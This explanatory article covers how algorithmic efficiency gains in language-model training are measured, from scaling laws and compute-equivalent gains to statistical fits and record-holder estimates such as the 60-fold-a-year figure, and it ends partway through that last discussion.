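# Algorithmic efficiency gains in AI: how fast they have run and whether reasoning training could speed them up

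## What an algorithmic efficiency gain is and how it is expressed

In machine learning, an algorithmic efficiency gain is a reduction in the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. Computer scientists judge an ordinary algorithm, such as one that sorts a list, by the number of operations it needs. Researchers who study progress in AI similarly compare how much computation it took to train models from different years, such as 2023 and 2025, to the same score. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, published estimates of the yearly reduction range from about 2-fold to about 60-fold. The estimates differ partly because data are limited and partly because researchers use the same term for different measurements. It is also unclear whether the pace has changed since 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before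 answering.

### Counting the computation

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training gradually adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, so that it assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. The unit of computation is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single addition or multiplication.

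Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out how many of these a training run takes. Passing one token forward through a model with N parameters costs about 2N operations, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. The backward pass, which finds out how each parameter should change, costs about twice that, or 4N. Over D training tokens, the total training compute C comes to

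C ≈ 6ND

The formula leaves out some small terms, including one for computation that grows with the length of the context. It applies to dense models, which use every parameter on every token.

DeepMind's Gopher model, described in 2021, had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP by the formula. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) puts the same run at 5.76 × 10²³, so the formula's estimate is about an eighth lower. The paper's own model, Chinchilla, used a similar amount of compute but had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP by the formula.

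### Loss and the scaling law

Researchers usually measure a language model's performance by its cross-entropy loss, or "loss" for short. To compute it, they take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average over a body of text. A lower loss is better. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, the same uncertainty as choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens.

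Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted the results with a scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, since real text is never fully predictable. The A term is the added loss from having only N parameters, and the B term is the added loss from training on only D tokens. The constants are fitted to experimental results, and the fit is easy to get wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure in the Hoffmann paper and found that the published constants did not fit them. The fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had rounded its exponents too coarsely. The corrected values in *Chinchilla Scaling* are E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348,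 B = 2,085 and β = 0.366.

Because both exponents are near a third, the penalties shrink slowly. Halving both takes roughly seven times the parameters and seven times the tokens, and so nearly fifty times the compute. Small differences in loss therefore correspond to large differences in compute, which is one reason researchers prefer to express progress in terms of compute. But a scaling law describes only the range in which it was fitted. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, warns that the slope can differ from one experimental regime to another.

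The corrected law also implies that a fixed training budget gives the best results at about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers deliberately train many small models far beyond that ratio because a small model trained for longer takes little compute to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Such a model looks inefficient if only training compute is counted.

### Stages of training, and the cost of use

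Pre-training is the stage described so far, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Post-training then shapes how the model answers and reasons. It used to be cheap by comparison. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated that the further training used in the techniques they surveyed typically cost less than 1 percent as much as pre-training.

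Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, some procedure scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reasoning training is a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a model for working through a problem at length to a correct answer.

Inference compute is the computation that goes into each use of the finished model. A model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token, so writing ten thousand tokens of reasoning uses about a hundred times as much compute per question as replying in a hundred tokens with a model of the same size. Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one.

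### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Suppose someone finds a better way to train. Davidson and colleagues set out how to express the improvement in units of compute:

1. Train a model by the older method with compute C, allocated as well as that method allows, and measure its performance.
2. Train a model with the improvement, using the same compute C, and measure its higher performance.
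3. Estimate the compute C′ at which the older method would have reached that higher performance.
4. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

For example, the corrected scaling law gives Gopher a loss of 2.000 and Chinchilla a loss of 1.974 for about the same compute. Chinchilla's penalty for having few parameters is 0.031 larger, but its penalty for training on few tokens is 0.057 smaller. The older recipe, from Kaplan and colleagues, was to use a tenfold increase in compute for 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. If Gopher is enlarged by that rule, the law gives it a loss of 1.974 at about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Chinchilla took 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, so the compute-equivalent gain is about 2.6. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculated a similar gain of 2 to 4 times for the same change of recipe at the scale of the largest models of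 their time.

The result depends on which older method is used for comparison. Most large models before Chinchilla trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. If Gopher's developers had kept to that number and only added parameters, the same arithmetic would give a nearly sevenfold gain. Some changes also bring larger gains in runs that use more compute. A gain on one test may not carry over to others. Davidson and colleagues note that teaching a model to use a calculator may improve its arithmetic as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, but help very little elsewhere, whereas extra pre-training tends to help on tasks of all kinds.

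A 2026 essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. Chinchilla used nearly the same training compute as Gopher, but its effective compute, in units of Gopher-style training, was 2.6 × 5.9 × 10²³, or about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than double Gopher's.

### Yearly factors and halving times

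Some studies state the pace as a yearly factor g, the number of times less compute that the same performance needs after twelve months. Others give a halving time, the number of months in which the compute needed falls by half. One converts to the other by

halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

| Yearly factor | Halving time | Total fall over three years | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
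| 2× | 12.0 months | 8× | 6.6 years |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 27× | 4.2 years |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 1,000× | 2.0 years |
| 60× | 2.0 months | 216,000× | 1.1 years |

Halving times make the estimates look closer together than they are. Over three years, a halving time of 7.6 months amounts to an efficiency gain of 27 times, while one of 2.0 months amounts to a gain of 216,000 times.

A yearly factor can also include a one-time jump. Suppose progress runs at 3× a year, and a new technique then cuts the compute needed by a further factor of ten, once. The technique is worth about two years and one month of ordinary progress. The measured gain would be 30× in the year it arrived and 3× again the year after. A lasting change in the growth rate would show up in every later year, so the two are hard to distinguish from a short record.

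Forecasters need the rate because effective compute grows through both bigger budgets and better methods. Ajeya Cotra's "bioanchors" model, one of the best-known forecasts of when AI might reach human-level generality, originally had a median of around 2050. The Epoch AI essay cites the writer Scott Alexander's argument that this may have been over a decade too late because Cotra had underestimated algorithmic progress. Rules based on compute thresholds also depend on this rate. Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP because a run of that size could produce a dangerous model. At 3× a year, an equally capable model would need only 10²³ FLOP after about four years, and at 60× a year, after about thirteen months. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates between those two rates and infers that regulators would have to keep lowering the limit and monitor smaller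 and smaller clusters of chips. Barnett argues that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics processor were eventually enough to train a dangerous model.

### What "algorithmic" leaves out

In most of the literature, the term "algorithmic efficiency gain" loosely covers gains from better training data as well as from better algorithms. Studies that compare models by score, compute and release date capture every reason a newer model needs less compute, including better data. Developers now filter and mix their text more carefully and add synthetic text written by other models. The Epoch AI essay suggests that most of the measured gain may come from such data improvements, so it uses the newer term "software progress".

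Distillation is the extreme case. DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT, kept 97 percent of the original's capabilities with 40 percent fewer parameters and took about 3 percent of the training compute, according to figures that the essay repeats. That counts as a gain of more than thirtyfold, but the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train BERT, and DistilBERT needed BERT's outputs to learn with so little compute. Distillation therefore reduces the compute needed to match the best existing model but does not, by itself, let anyone surpass that model with the same amount of compute.

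### Early measurements in computer vision, and the problem of the frontier

The method comes from image recognition. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) used AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the wave of interest in neural networks, as its baseline. Hernandez and Brown trained public versions of later networks until each matched AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image collection. AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label 79.1 percent of the time. They calculated the compute used in training by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images processed. By 2019 the best network, EfficientNet, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved every 16 months, or fallen by a factor of 1.7 a year. Hardware improving at the original pace of Moore's law would have become 11 times more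 efficient over the same seven years. Fewer passes through the images accounted for a factor of 22 of the gain, and less compute per pass accounted for a factor of 2.

The figure depends on when AlexNet's creators stopped training it. The model had reached 78.8 percent accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and Hernandez and Brown point out that stopping there would have made the gain 30-fold.

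Hernandez and Brown measured catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to repeat something a model can already do. This leaves out whatever compute AlexNet itself saved over earlier systems, and they thought such frontier progress was probably the larger part of the total. They imagined scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing system, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo, and guessed that this might have taken a thousand times AlphaGo's compute or more. Such a comparison would take too much compute to run, so estimates of frontier progress have to extrapolate a scaling law. Catch-up progress governs how soon a developer with a smaller budget can match the leader, while frontier progress governs how soon anyone can build a model with new capabilities.

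Even within catch-up progress, the measured rate depends on the performance target. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated a halving time of 7.7 months for a target of 60 percent accuracy on ImageNet (counting only the top guess) and 0.67 months for 88 percent, which was close to the best result at the time. Early networks could reach an easy target with somewhat more compute but might have needed an extremely large amount to reach a hard one, so nearly all the credit for reaching the hard target goes to better methods.

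Erdil and Besiroglu avoided choosing a target by fitting one formula to more than a hundred published image models. In this formula, accuracy depends on compute and data, and a trend over calendar time makes both more effective. Comparing the strength of the time trend with that of compute gives the halving time. They estimated it at nine months, or a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months. Nearly all of the gain came from using compute, rather than data, more efficiently.

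Erdil and Besiroglu's formula assumes that the rate is the same every year because they had too few models to estimate each year separately. They warned readers not to take the result as evidence that the pace had been steady. Ho and colleagues later applied the approach to language models, and their formula also assumes that progress compounds at a constant rate.

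## Statistical fits to the record of published models

Most long-run estimates for language models come from fitting a single formula to the record of published systems, as Erdil and Besiroglu did for image models. This approach needs no new training runs, so it can cover hundreds of systems over a decade. But developers were raising their compute budgets and improving their methods at the same time, so the formula has to divide the rise in performance between the two.

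### From a scaling law to a halving time

Ho and colleagues gathered more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and evaluated 25 models themselves. The scores are perplexities on three long-used text datasets: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both from Wikipedia, and Penn Treebank. Only 231 models had the perplexity, publication date, parameter count and number of training tokens that the formula needs. They date from 2012 to 2023 and span eight orders of magnitude in compute. Some papers describe several similar models, so the main analysis uses at most three from each paper, which removes about 50 more.

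The formula starts from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. Ho and colleagues replaced the parameter count N and the token count D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the publication year Y, starting from a reference year Y₀:

N_eff = N × exp(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

A model from 2022 then performs like a larger model from 2018 that trained on more text. Putting these quantities into the scaling law gives

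L = E + (A/N^α) × exp(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × exp(−β_year(Y − Y₀))

Here α_year is α times α′, and β_year is β times β′, so the yearly growth in parameter efficiency is α_year/α and in data efficiency is β_year/β. Each rate is how fast the loss falls with time divided by how fast it falls with scale. If the fit understates the effect of scale, it overstates algorithmic progress by the same factor.

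The rates convert into doubling times, T_N = (α/α_year) ln 2 for effective parameters and T_D = (β/β_year) ln 2 for effective data. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so the two growth rates add, and the doubling time for effective compute is

T_C = (1/T_N + 1/T_D)^−1

Effective compute doubles in the same time that the compute needed for a fixed loss halves. The published coefficients α = 0.068 and α_year = 0.004 imply that effective parameters double every 11.8 years, and β = 0.040 and β_year = 0.036 imply that effective data doubles every 9.2 months. Adding the two growth rates gives a doubling time of 8.7 months for effective compute, close to the median of 8.4 months that Ho and colleagues report.

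Neither yearly coefficient is statistically distinguishable from zero, so the evidence does not support the literal reading of these numbers, that almost all progress came from better use of data. When Ho and colleagues refitted the formula to random resamples of their data, a high value for one coefficient tended to come with a low value for the other, but the sum of the two was positive about 95 percent of the time. We can therefore learn something about total progress from the record, but very little about how that progress divides between parameters and data.

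Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula by leave-one-out cross-validation, which means fitting the formula without one model, predicting that model's score, and repeating this for every model. Their preferred version gives each of the three bodies of text its own A and B but uses the same exponents and rate of progress for all of them. It leaves out E, the irreducible loss, which is hard to estimate precisely from the data. This version accounts for about 91 percent of the variation in the scores left out of the fitting.

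Some versions let the exponents change over time, so that newer methods gain more from each increase in compute. These did almost as well, accounting for 88 to 91 percent of the variation, so cross-validation gives little reason to prefer a uniform multiplier on compute over a gain that grows with scale. The choice matters a great deal when extrapolating to models much larger or smaller than those in the data.

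### How firm the eight months are

The paper appeared as a preprint and later in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Both abstracts give a halving time of about eight months, but the estimates behind that number differ between versions. The yearly factors below are converted from the reported halving times.

| Version and fit | Halving time | Reported interval | Yearly factor |
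|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, preferred formula | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 months | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) |
| Preprint, ten best formulas | 7.8 months | 1.5 to 17.6 months | 2.9× (1.6× to 256×) |
| NeurIPS, preferred formula | 6.1 months | 3.3 to 11.3 months | 3.9× (2.1× to 12×) |
| NeurIPS, formulas combined | 7.5 months | 1.7 to 22.5 months | 3.0× (1.4× to 133×) |

The preprint's abstract gives a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months for the doubling time. The NeurIPS abstract gives a 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months, which is much wider even though its confidence level is lower. The body of the NeurIPS version labels nearly the same range, 1.7 to 22.5 months, as a 95 percent interval. This wider range is the better guide to what the data can support because it includes uncertainty about which formula is right. Its fast end, 1.7 months, implies that compute requirements fall more than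 a hundredfold a year, and Ho and colleagues say they are sceptical of doubling times that short.

Several checks left the central estimate roughly unchanged. Adding a term for vocabulary size, which affects perplexity, gave 8.0 months. Directly measuring how much compute later models used to match three well-known older ones gave 6 to 15 months. Context length is a more serious concern. Newer models can take more preceding text into account, which lowers their loss, and Ho and colleagues roughly calculate that this accounts for 10 to 60 percent of the yearly improvement from algorithmic progress. Whether to count it separately is debatable, since handling long contexts with little compute is itself an algorithmic achievement.

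Ho and colleagues also tested whether the pace had changed by fitting one rate before a cutoff year and another after it, with cutoffs from 2016 to 2020. The later rate was faster each time, but the difference was pronounced only for the start of 2017 and usually marginal otherwise. They did not regard this as strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and they noted that the test had too little statistical power to rule out a smaller one. A decade of models was not enough to settle whether the pace had changed, which suggests that a change in 2024 would be hard to detect from the few years since.

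The one innovation that stood out was the transformer, a network design introduced in 2017 and now used in nearly all language models. Ho and colleagues added a term for it to the formula and estimated a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2 times, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. That amounts to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. The basic formula cannot represent such a jump, so it spreads the gain over the surrounding years.

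### Scaling, algorithms and the 22,000-fold figure

Ho and colleagues estimated how much of the improvement came from scale using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. They added the factors one at a time, recorded how much each one improved the predicted perplexity, and averaged over the orders in which the factors could be added. Scaling up models and datasets accounted for 60 to 95 percent of the gains, and algorithms for the other 5 to 40 percent.

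The share of improvement that comes from efficiency gains depends on which models one compares. It is about 41 percent from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 one of a newer type, 19 percent from the 2012 network to GPT-3, and only 5 percent from an early transformer of 2018 to GPT-2 a year later. Ho and colleagues' cutoff test gave no sign that algorithmic progress slowed after the transformer arrived, so they think the share most likely fell because compute budgets grew faster.

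The paper's best-known estimate is that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 was worth about 22,000 times more compute. Ho and colleagues began at 2014 because the earliest model whose training compute they knew dates from that year, but later work sometimes gives the period as 2012 to 2023, the span of the whole dataset. They estimate that physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. Multiplying the two gives 22-billion-fold growth in effective compute, of which somewhat under two-thirds, on a logarithmic scale, came from physical compute.

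The 22,000-fold gain was calculated by compounding a halving time over nine years, not observed. A halving time of 7.5 months gives 14.4 halvings, and 2 to the power 14.4 is about 22,000. The preprint's preferred halving time of 8.4 months would give about 7,400, and the conference version's preferred 6.1 months would give more than 200,000.

No pair of models in the dataset shows even a 10,000-fold gain. Ho and colleagues point out that this is partly unavoidable, because early researchers were unlikely to have trained their models with enormous amounts of compute, and an efficient modern model can only be compared with runs that took place. But they also note that many improvements depend on scale, which is a reason to doubt the number itself. They put the saving from Chinchilla's recipe at 1.75 times for a model the size of GPT-2 and 4 times for one the size of PaLM, a Google model with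 540 billion parameters. Older network designs can even be more efficient than transformers in small runs. Multiplying gains from different scales may therefore give a total that no single model could achieve. Ho and colleagues say they have no compelling evidence that all the modern methods together would let an extremely small model match a much larger one. Controlled training experiments have since examined the figure directly.

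### When the better laboratories choose different amounts of compute

A more basic objection is that the fits assume every model published in a given year has the same algorithmic quality. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, calls this hard to believe if taken literally, because it rules out one company having better algorithms than another, or than a university group, in the same year. If quality differed only at random, the fit would be noisier but still right on average. But laboratories choose how much compute and data to use after seeing, perhaps in small experiments, how good their methods are, so unmeasured quality may be correlated with scale. The regression would then attribute part of the effect of one to the other.

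The bias can run in either direction. If laboratories that are good at assembling large datasets also tend to have better methods, their models do well for both reasons, but the fit measures only dataset size and credits the whole gain to it. The fit then overstates the effect of scale and understates algorithmic progress. If instead a laboratory with better methods can lead the market with a modest training run, while a weaker rival needs far more data to keep up, large runs perform less well than their size would suggest. In that case the fit understates the effect of scale and overstates algorithmic progress.

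Whitfill ran a simulation to see how large the error could be. It used the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data, with artificial losses in which data efficiency grew by exactly 45 percent a year. The regression estimated growth of 16.5 percent a year when the correlation between hidden quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. These estimates depend on how widely quality varies between laboratories. Whitfill had to assume that variation and warns readers not to take the exact sizes seriously.

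Whitfill compared exponents for a hint about which direction applies in practice. The exponent on data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, where the methods stay the same and only scale changes, but 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. Since the rate of progress is β_year/β, an exponent nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. Correcting for this would lower the estimated growth in data efficiency from about 2.5× a year to about 1.1×.

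Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and there are other explanations for the gap. The experimental exponent applies only to the loss above the irreducible term E. The preferred formula of Ho and colleagues has no E, so its exponent applies to the whole loss, which falls proportionally more slowly. Ho and colleagues considered this explanation but gave it little weight, because versions of their formula with E had similar exponents. They thought the range of the data mattered more. About 80 percent of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, and over much of that range the steep scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues has a similar slope to the shallow one of Kaplan and colleagues. The factor of nine is therefore better treated as an indication of how large the error could be than as a correction.

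### Measuring the effect of compute within model families

One way to reduce the problem is to measure the effect of compute only among models that share the same methods. Developers often release a family of models in several sizes, which differ in compute but very little in algorithms, so hidden quality distorts the comparison less.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, did this with two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Their measure of performance is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do by themselves. It is the length of software task, in the time a person would need, that a model completes half the time. In their framework,

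growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises for each 1 percent of extra compute. Once the comparison within families has fixed γ, and the growth of horizons and of compute is known, algorithmic efficiency is what remains. The answer was about 3.5× a year, which they describe as consistent with Ho and colleagues.

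A single slope fitted all 30 of Whitfill and colleagues' data points fairly well, accounting for 91 percent of the variation within families, though there was some levelling off among the largest models. Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same body of text, so the largest model had far fewer tokens per parameter. Adjusting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95 percent. But most of the horizons were inferred from benchmark scores, METR-style tests of the Llama models were less careful than usual, and the data cover only two model families. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive.

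Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the same idea with a broader measure of performance. A typical benchmark is useful for only a year or two before the best models score close to the maximum, which makes long comparisons difficult. They therefore combined 38 benchmarks into one scale by assuming that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. They could estimate both from 1,324 scores for 179 models because there was enough overlap in the benchmarks on which different models were tested. On this scale, the original GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best available models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

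To get from capability to efficiency, they assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

The slope k measures how much capability improves with more compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. Estimates of k within each of the first three main generations of Meta's Llama models average 0.168. With k fixed at that value, each model's capability and compute determine its b. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which implies a yearly efficiency gain of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6×.

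The range around that figure runs from 1× to 50×, mostly because of k. The original Llama models imply about 5× a year, Llama 2 about 4× and Llama 3.1 about 20×. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to leave it out. They also repeated the analysis with other reasonable choices:

| How they estimated the rate | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
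| k from Llama families, models at the frontier of capability | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| k from Llama families, models at the frontier of efficiency | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| As in the first row, with distilled models and Qwen 2.5 added | 5× | not stated |
| k from all models together, frontier of efficiency | 3.5× | 2.6× to 4.8× |
| k from all models together, frontier of capability | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× |
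| One regression on compute and release date | 20× | 7× to 40× |

The narrowest range in the table, 2.6× to 4.8×, is not the most trustworthy, because it accounts for statistical noise but not for bias. It comes from estimating k from all models together, which uses much more data. But newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the slope includes some of the benefit of the methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore expect this approach to overestimate k and underestimate progress.

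The results vary so widely because the estimated growth in algorithmic efficiency depends heavily on k. Suppose frontier capability rises by 0.55 units a year, as in their data, and assume for illustration that training compute grows 4.5× a year. Algorithmic efficiency then has to grow about 3.5× a year if k is 0.20, 5.9× if k is 0.168, and about 22× if k is 0.12. All three combinations produce the same rise in capability, so only models that used unusually little or unusually much compute for their date can help to choose between them, and there are few of those. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says more generally that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by close to a factor of ten.

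Another doubt is whether the Qwen 2.5 models were distilled. Whitfill and colleagues chose the family because they thought it involved minimal distillation, but Ho, Denain and colleagues include it only in the version of their analysis that admits distilled models. If the smaller Qwen models learned from larger ones, they would perform unusually well for their recorded compute, which would make the slope within the family too shallow and the estimate of progress too high.

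### Allowing for differences between developers

Whitfill's objection also suggests putting the laboratory into the regression. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did so with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their measure is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, with a correction for guessing. They converted each score p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because scores flatten as they approach 0 or 100 percent, and fitted

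log-odds = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + residual

The period effect is shared by all models released in the same one of three periods, each nine to twelve months long, and represents progress across the whole field. The developer effect is a constant advantage for each of ten major companies, relative to small developers. The residual is whatever is specific to one model.

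The effect for the last period is 0.692. Dividing by the effect of compute gives 0.692/0.789 = 0.877, and 10 to the power 0.877 is 7.5. A model from the first period would therefore have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match one from the last. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19.5 months apart, so the gain is roughly 3.5× a year.

That average hides an odd pattern: the effect for the middle period is 0.702, slightly higher than for the last. The standard errors are too large to establish that shared efficiency improved almost eightfold in less than a year and then stopped improving, as these estimates would suggest. The pattern may also come from the makeup of the dataset. Many entries are versions fine-tuned, or trained further, from an existing base model; 211 base models account for 770 entries on the leaderboard that supplied most of the data. A version uploaded late in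 2024 may be built on a base model from the year before, which would blur the differences between periods.

The estimate also depends heavily on the sample. For the 122 models from major developers, the period effects are not statistically significant, and the implied gain from the first period to the last is about 2.2×. For the 61 of these models that used the most compute, the implied gain is about 51×, largely because the estimated benefit of compute is much lower in that group. On a mathematics benchmark, Mertens and colleagues found a shared gain of 11× for the full sample.

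Developers differed in efficiency, as Whitfill had supposed. By these estimates, DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft 60 times. Efficiency varied even more within companies. After the regression adjusts for compute, date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile among the major developers' models still turns compute into performance 41 times more efficiently than one at the 10th. Mertens and colleagues suggest experimentation, specialisation and fine-tuning as causes. Errors in the recorded compute must also contribute, since the figures for large proprietary models are estimates from a single website.

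Because of this within-company variation, developer effects do not fully answer Whitfill. They remove lasting differences between laboratories, but a company might still choose larger training runs for its better recipes, or for its worse ones. The residuals cannot be used to check this, because the fitting method makes them uncorrelated with compute in every case.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best models to compute. They compared the best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, GPT-4.5. The corrected score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 percent, and GPT-4.5 used an estimated 5,000 times more compute. Scaling contributed 2.9 to the change in log-odds, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between companies 0.3. The model-specific term subtracted 1.3, since GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards. The split depends heavily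 on GPT-4.5's estimated compute. When they left out models with such compute estimates, the top model became DeepSeek-V3 and the contribution of scaling fell to 1.5, still the largest of the four.

Compute can account for most of the improvement in models even when algorithmic progress is fast. This happens if, for example, methods become 3.5 times more efficient every year but the compute used to train the best models grows much faster. Compute's share would rise if spending accelerated and fall if it stalled, even if the rate of algorithmic progress stayed the same.

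### What the record leaves undetermined

The gain these fits measure comes from better data as well as better algorithms. More observations of the same kind would not separate the two, because the datasets record how many tokens each model trained on but not the quality of those tokens.

Distilled models can also inflate the measured gain, because the datasets leave out the compute used for the stronger models they were distilled from. These models are hard to exclude because companies often do not disclose how they trained their models. Ho, Denain and colleagues say that even o3, a leading OpenAI reasoning model, may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5.

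The fits also omit inference compute, which matters especially for reasoning models. If a model scores higher because it works longer on each question, the gain appears in these fits as more efficient use of training compute. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the models' inference compute. When they included these models, the estimated contribution of scaling to frontier progress fell, though it remained the largest factor. The older analysis by Ho and colleagues avoids the problem only because it measures pre-training and ends in 2023.

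Finally, a trend over calendar time does not show what causes the progress. Whitfill and colleagues assume that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and that compute for those experiments is the main constraint. In their model, once growth is steady, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to that of experimental compute, so halving one halves the other. If human researchers were the main constraint instead, progress could continue at much the same pace even if compute stalled. Compute grew rapidly throughout the period these studies cover, so both accounts fit the record. An estimate such as 3.5× a year describes progress during rapid compute growth, and using it to forecast a period of slower growth requires a further assumption about what drives discovery.

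## The cheapest models to reach a given score

A simpler method needs no formula linking compute to performance. Researchers choose a score, find the first model that reached it, and list every later model that did so with less training compute than any before it. They plot these models' training compute on a logarithmic scale against release date and fit a line, whose slope gives the yearly fall in compute needed to reach the score. Hernandez and Brown did much the same for AlexNet's accuracy, but they trained the later networks themselves and could see when each one matched it. Studies of language models rely on published scores and outside estimates of training compute, and they typically fit each line to only five or six models.

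### Sixteen-fold or sixty-fold

The estimate of 60× a year comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which Aaron Scher wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks. He set thresholds five points apart on the index and fitted a separate line for each. His main analysis uses only models whose compute estimates Epoch AI rates as "confident" or "likely".

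| Score to reach | Record holders | Period they span | Yearly factor | Weight in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | Mar 2023 to Aug 2025 | 16× | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | Mar 2023 to Apr 2024 | 70× | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | Mar 2023 to Jul 2025 | 11× | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | Mar 2023 to Jul 2025 | 8.6× | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | Jul 2024 to Jul 2025 | 210× | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | Dec 2024 to Sep 2025 | 17× | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | Jan 2025 to Sep 2025 | 26× | 8 |
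| 40 | 6 | Jan 2025 to Sep 2025 | 16× | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | Feb 2025 to Sep 2025 | 30,000× | 8 |
| 50 | 2 | Aug 2025 to Sep 2025 | 2.1× | 0 |
| 55 | 2 | Aug 2025 to Sep 2025 | 11× | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | Aug 2025 to Sep 2025 | 5.7× | 0 |

Scher chose the weights by judgement, giving more to thresholds with many record holders and none to those with only two. The weighted mean of the slopes is 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or 57× a year, which he rounds to 60×. The median of all twelve slopes is 16× a year.

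Much of the gap between the two comes from the threshold of 45. The first model to reach it was xAI's Grok 3, which took an unusually large amount of compute to train. About a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also reached it with much less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. Training did not become ten times more efficient in that week. Without this threshold, the weighted mean would be about 25×. Removing individual models matters less. When Scher left out Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, the weighted mean fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. But the median rises to 70× if less certain compute estimates are included, and falls to 13× if only the most certain ones are kept.

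Two features of the data push the estimated gains up. First, GPT-4 is the earliest model on the lines for 5, 10, 15 and 20, although it scored 21.5. Weaker models had passed some of the lower thresholds earlier, but they had no public compute estimates, so those lines start from a much larger model than the score required. Second, errors in the compute estimates don't cancel out, because each line tracks the minimum. A model with underestimated compute is likely to set a record, while a later model with overestimated compute drops out. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year because of a few wrong entries in the database.

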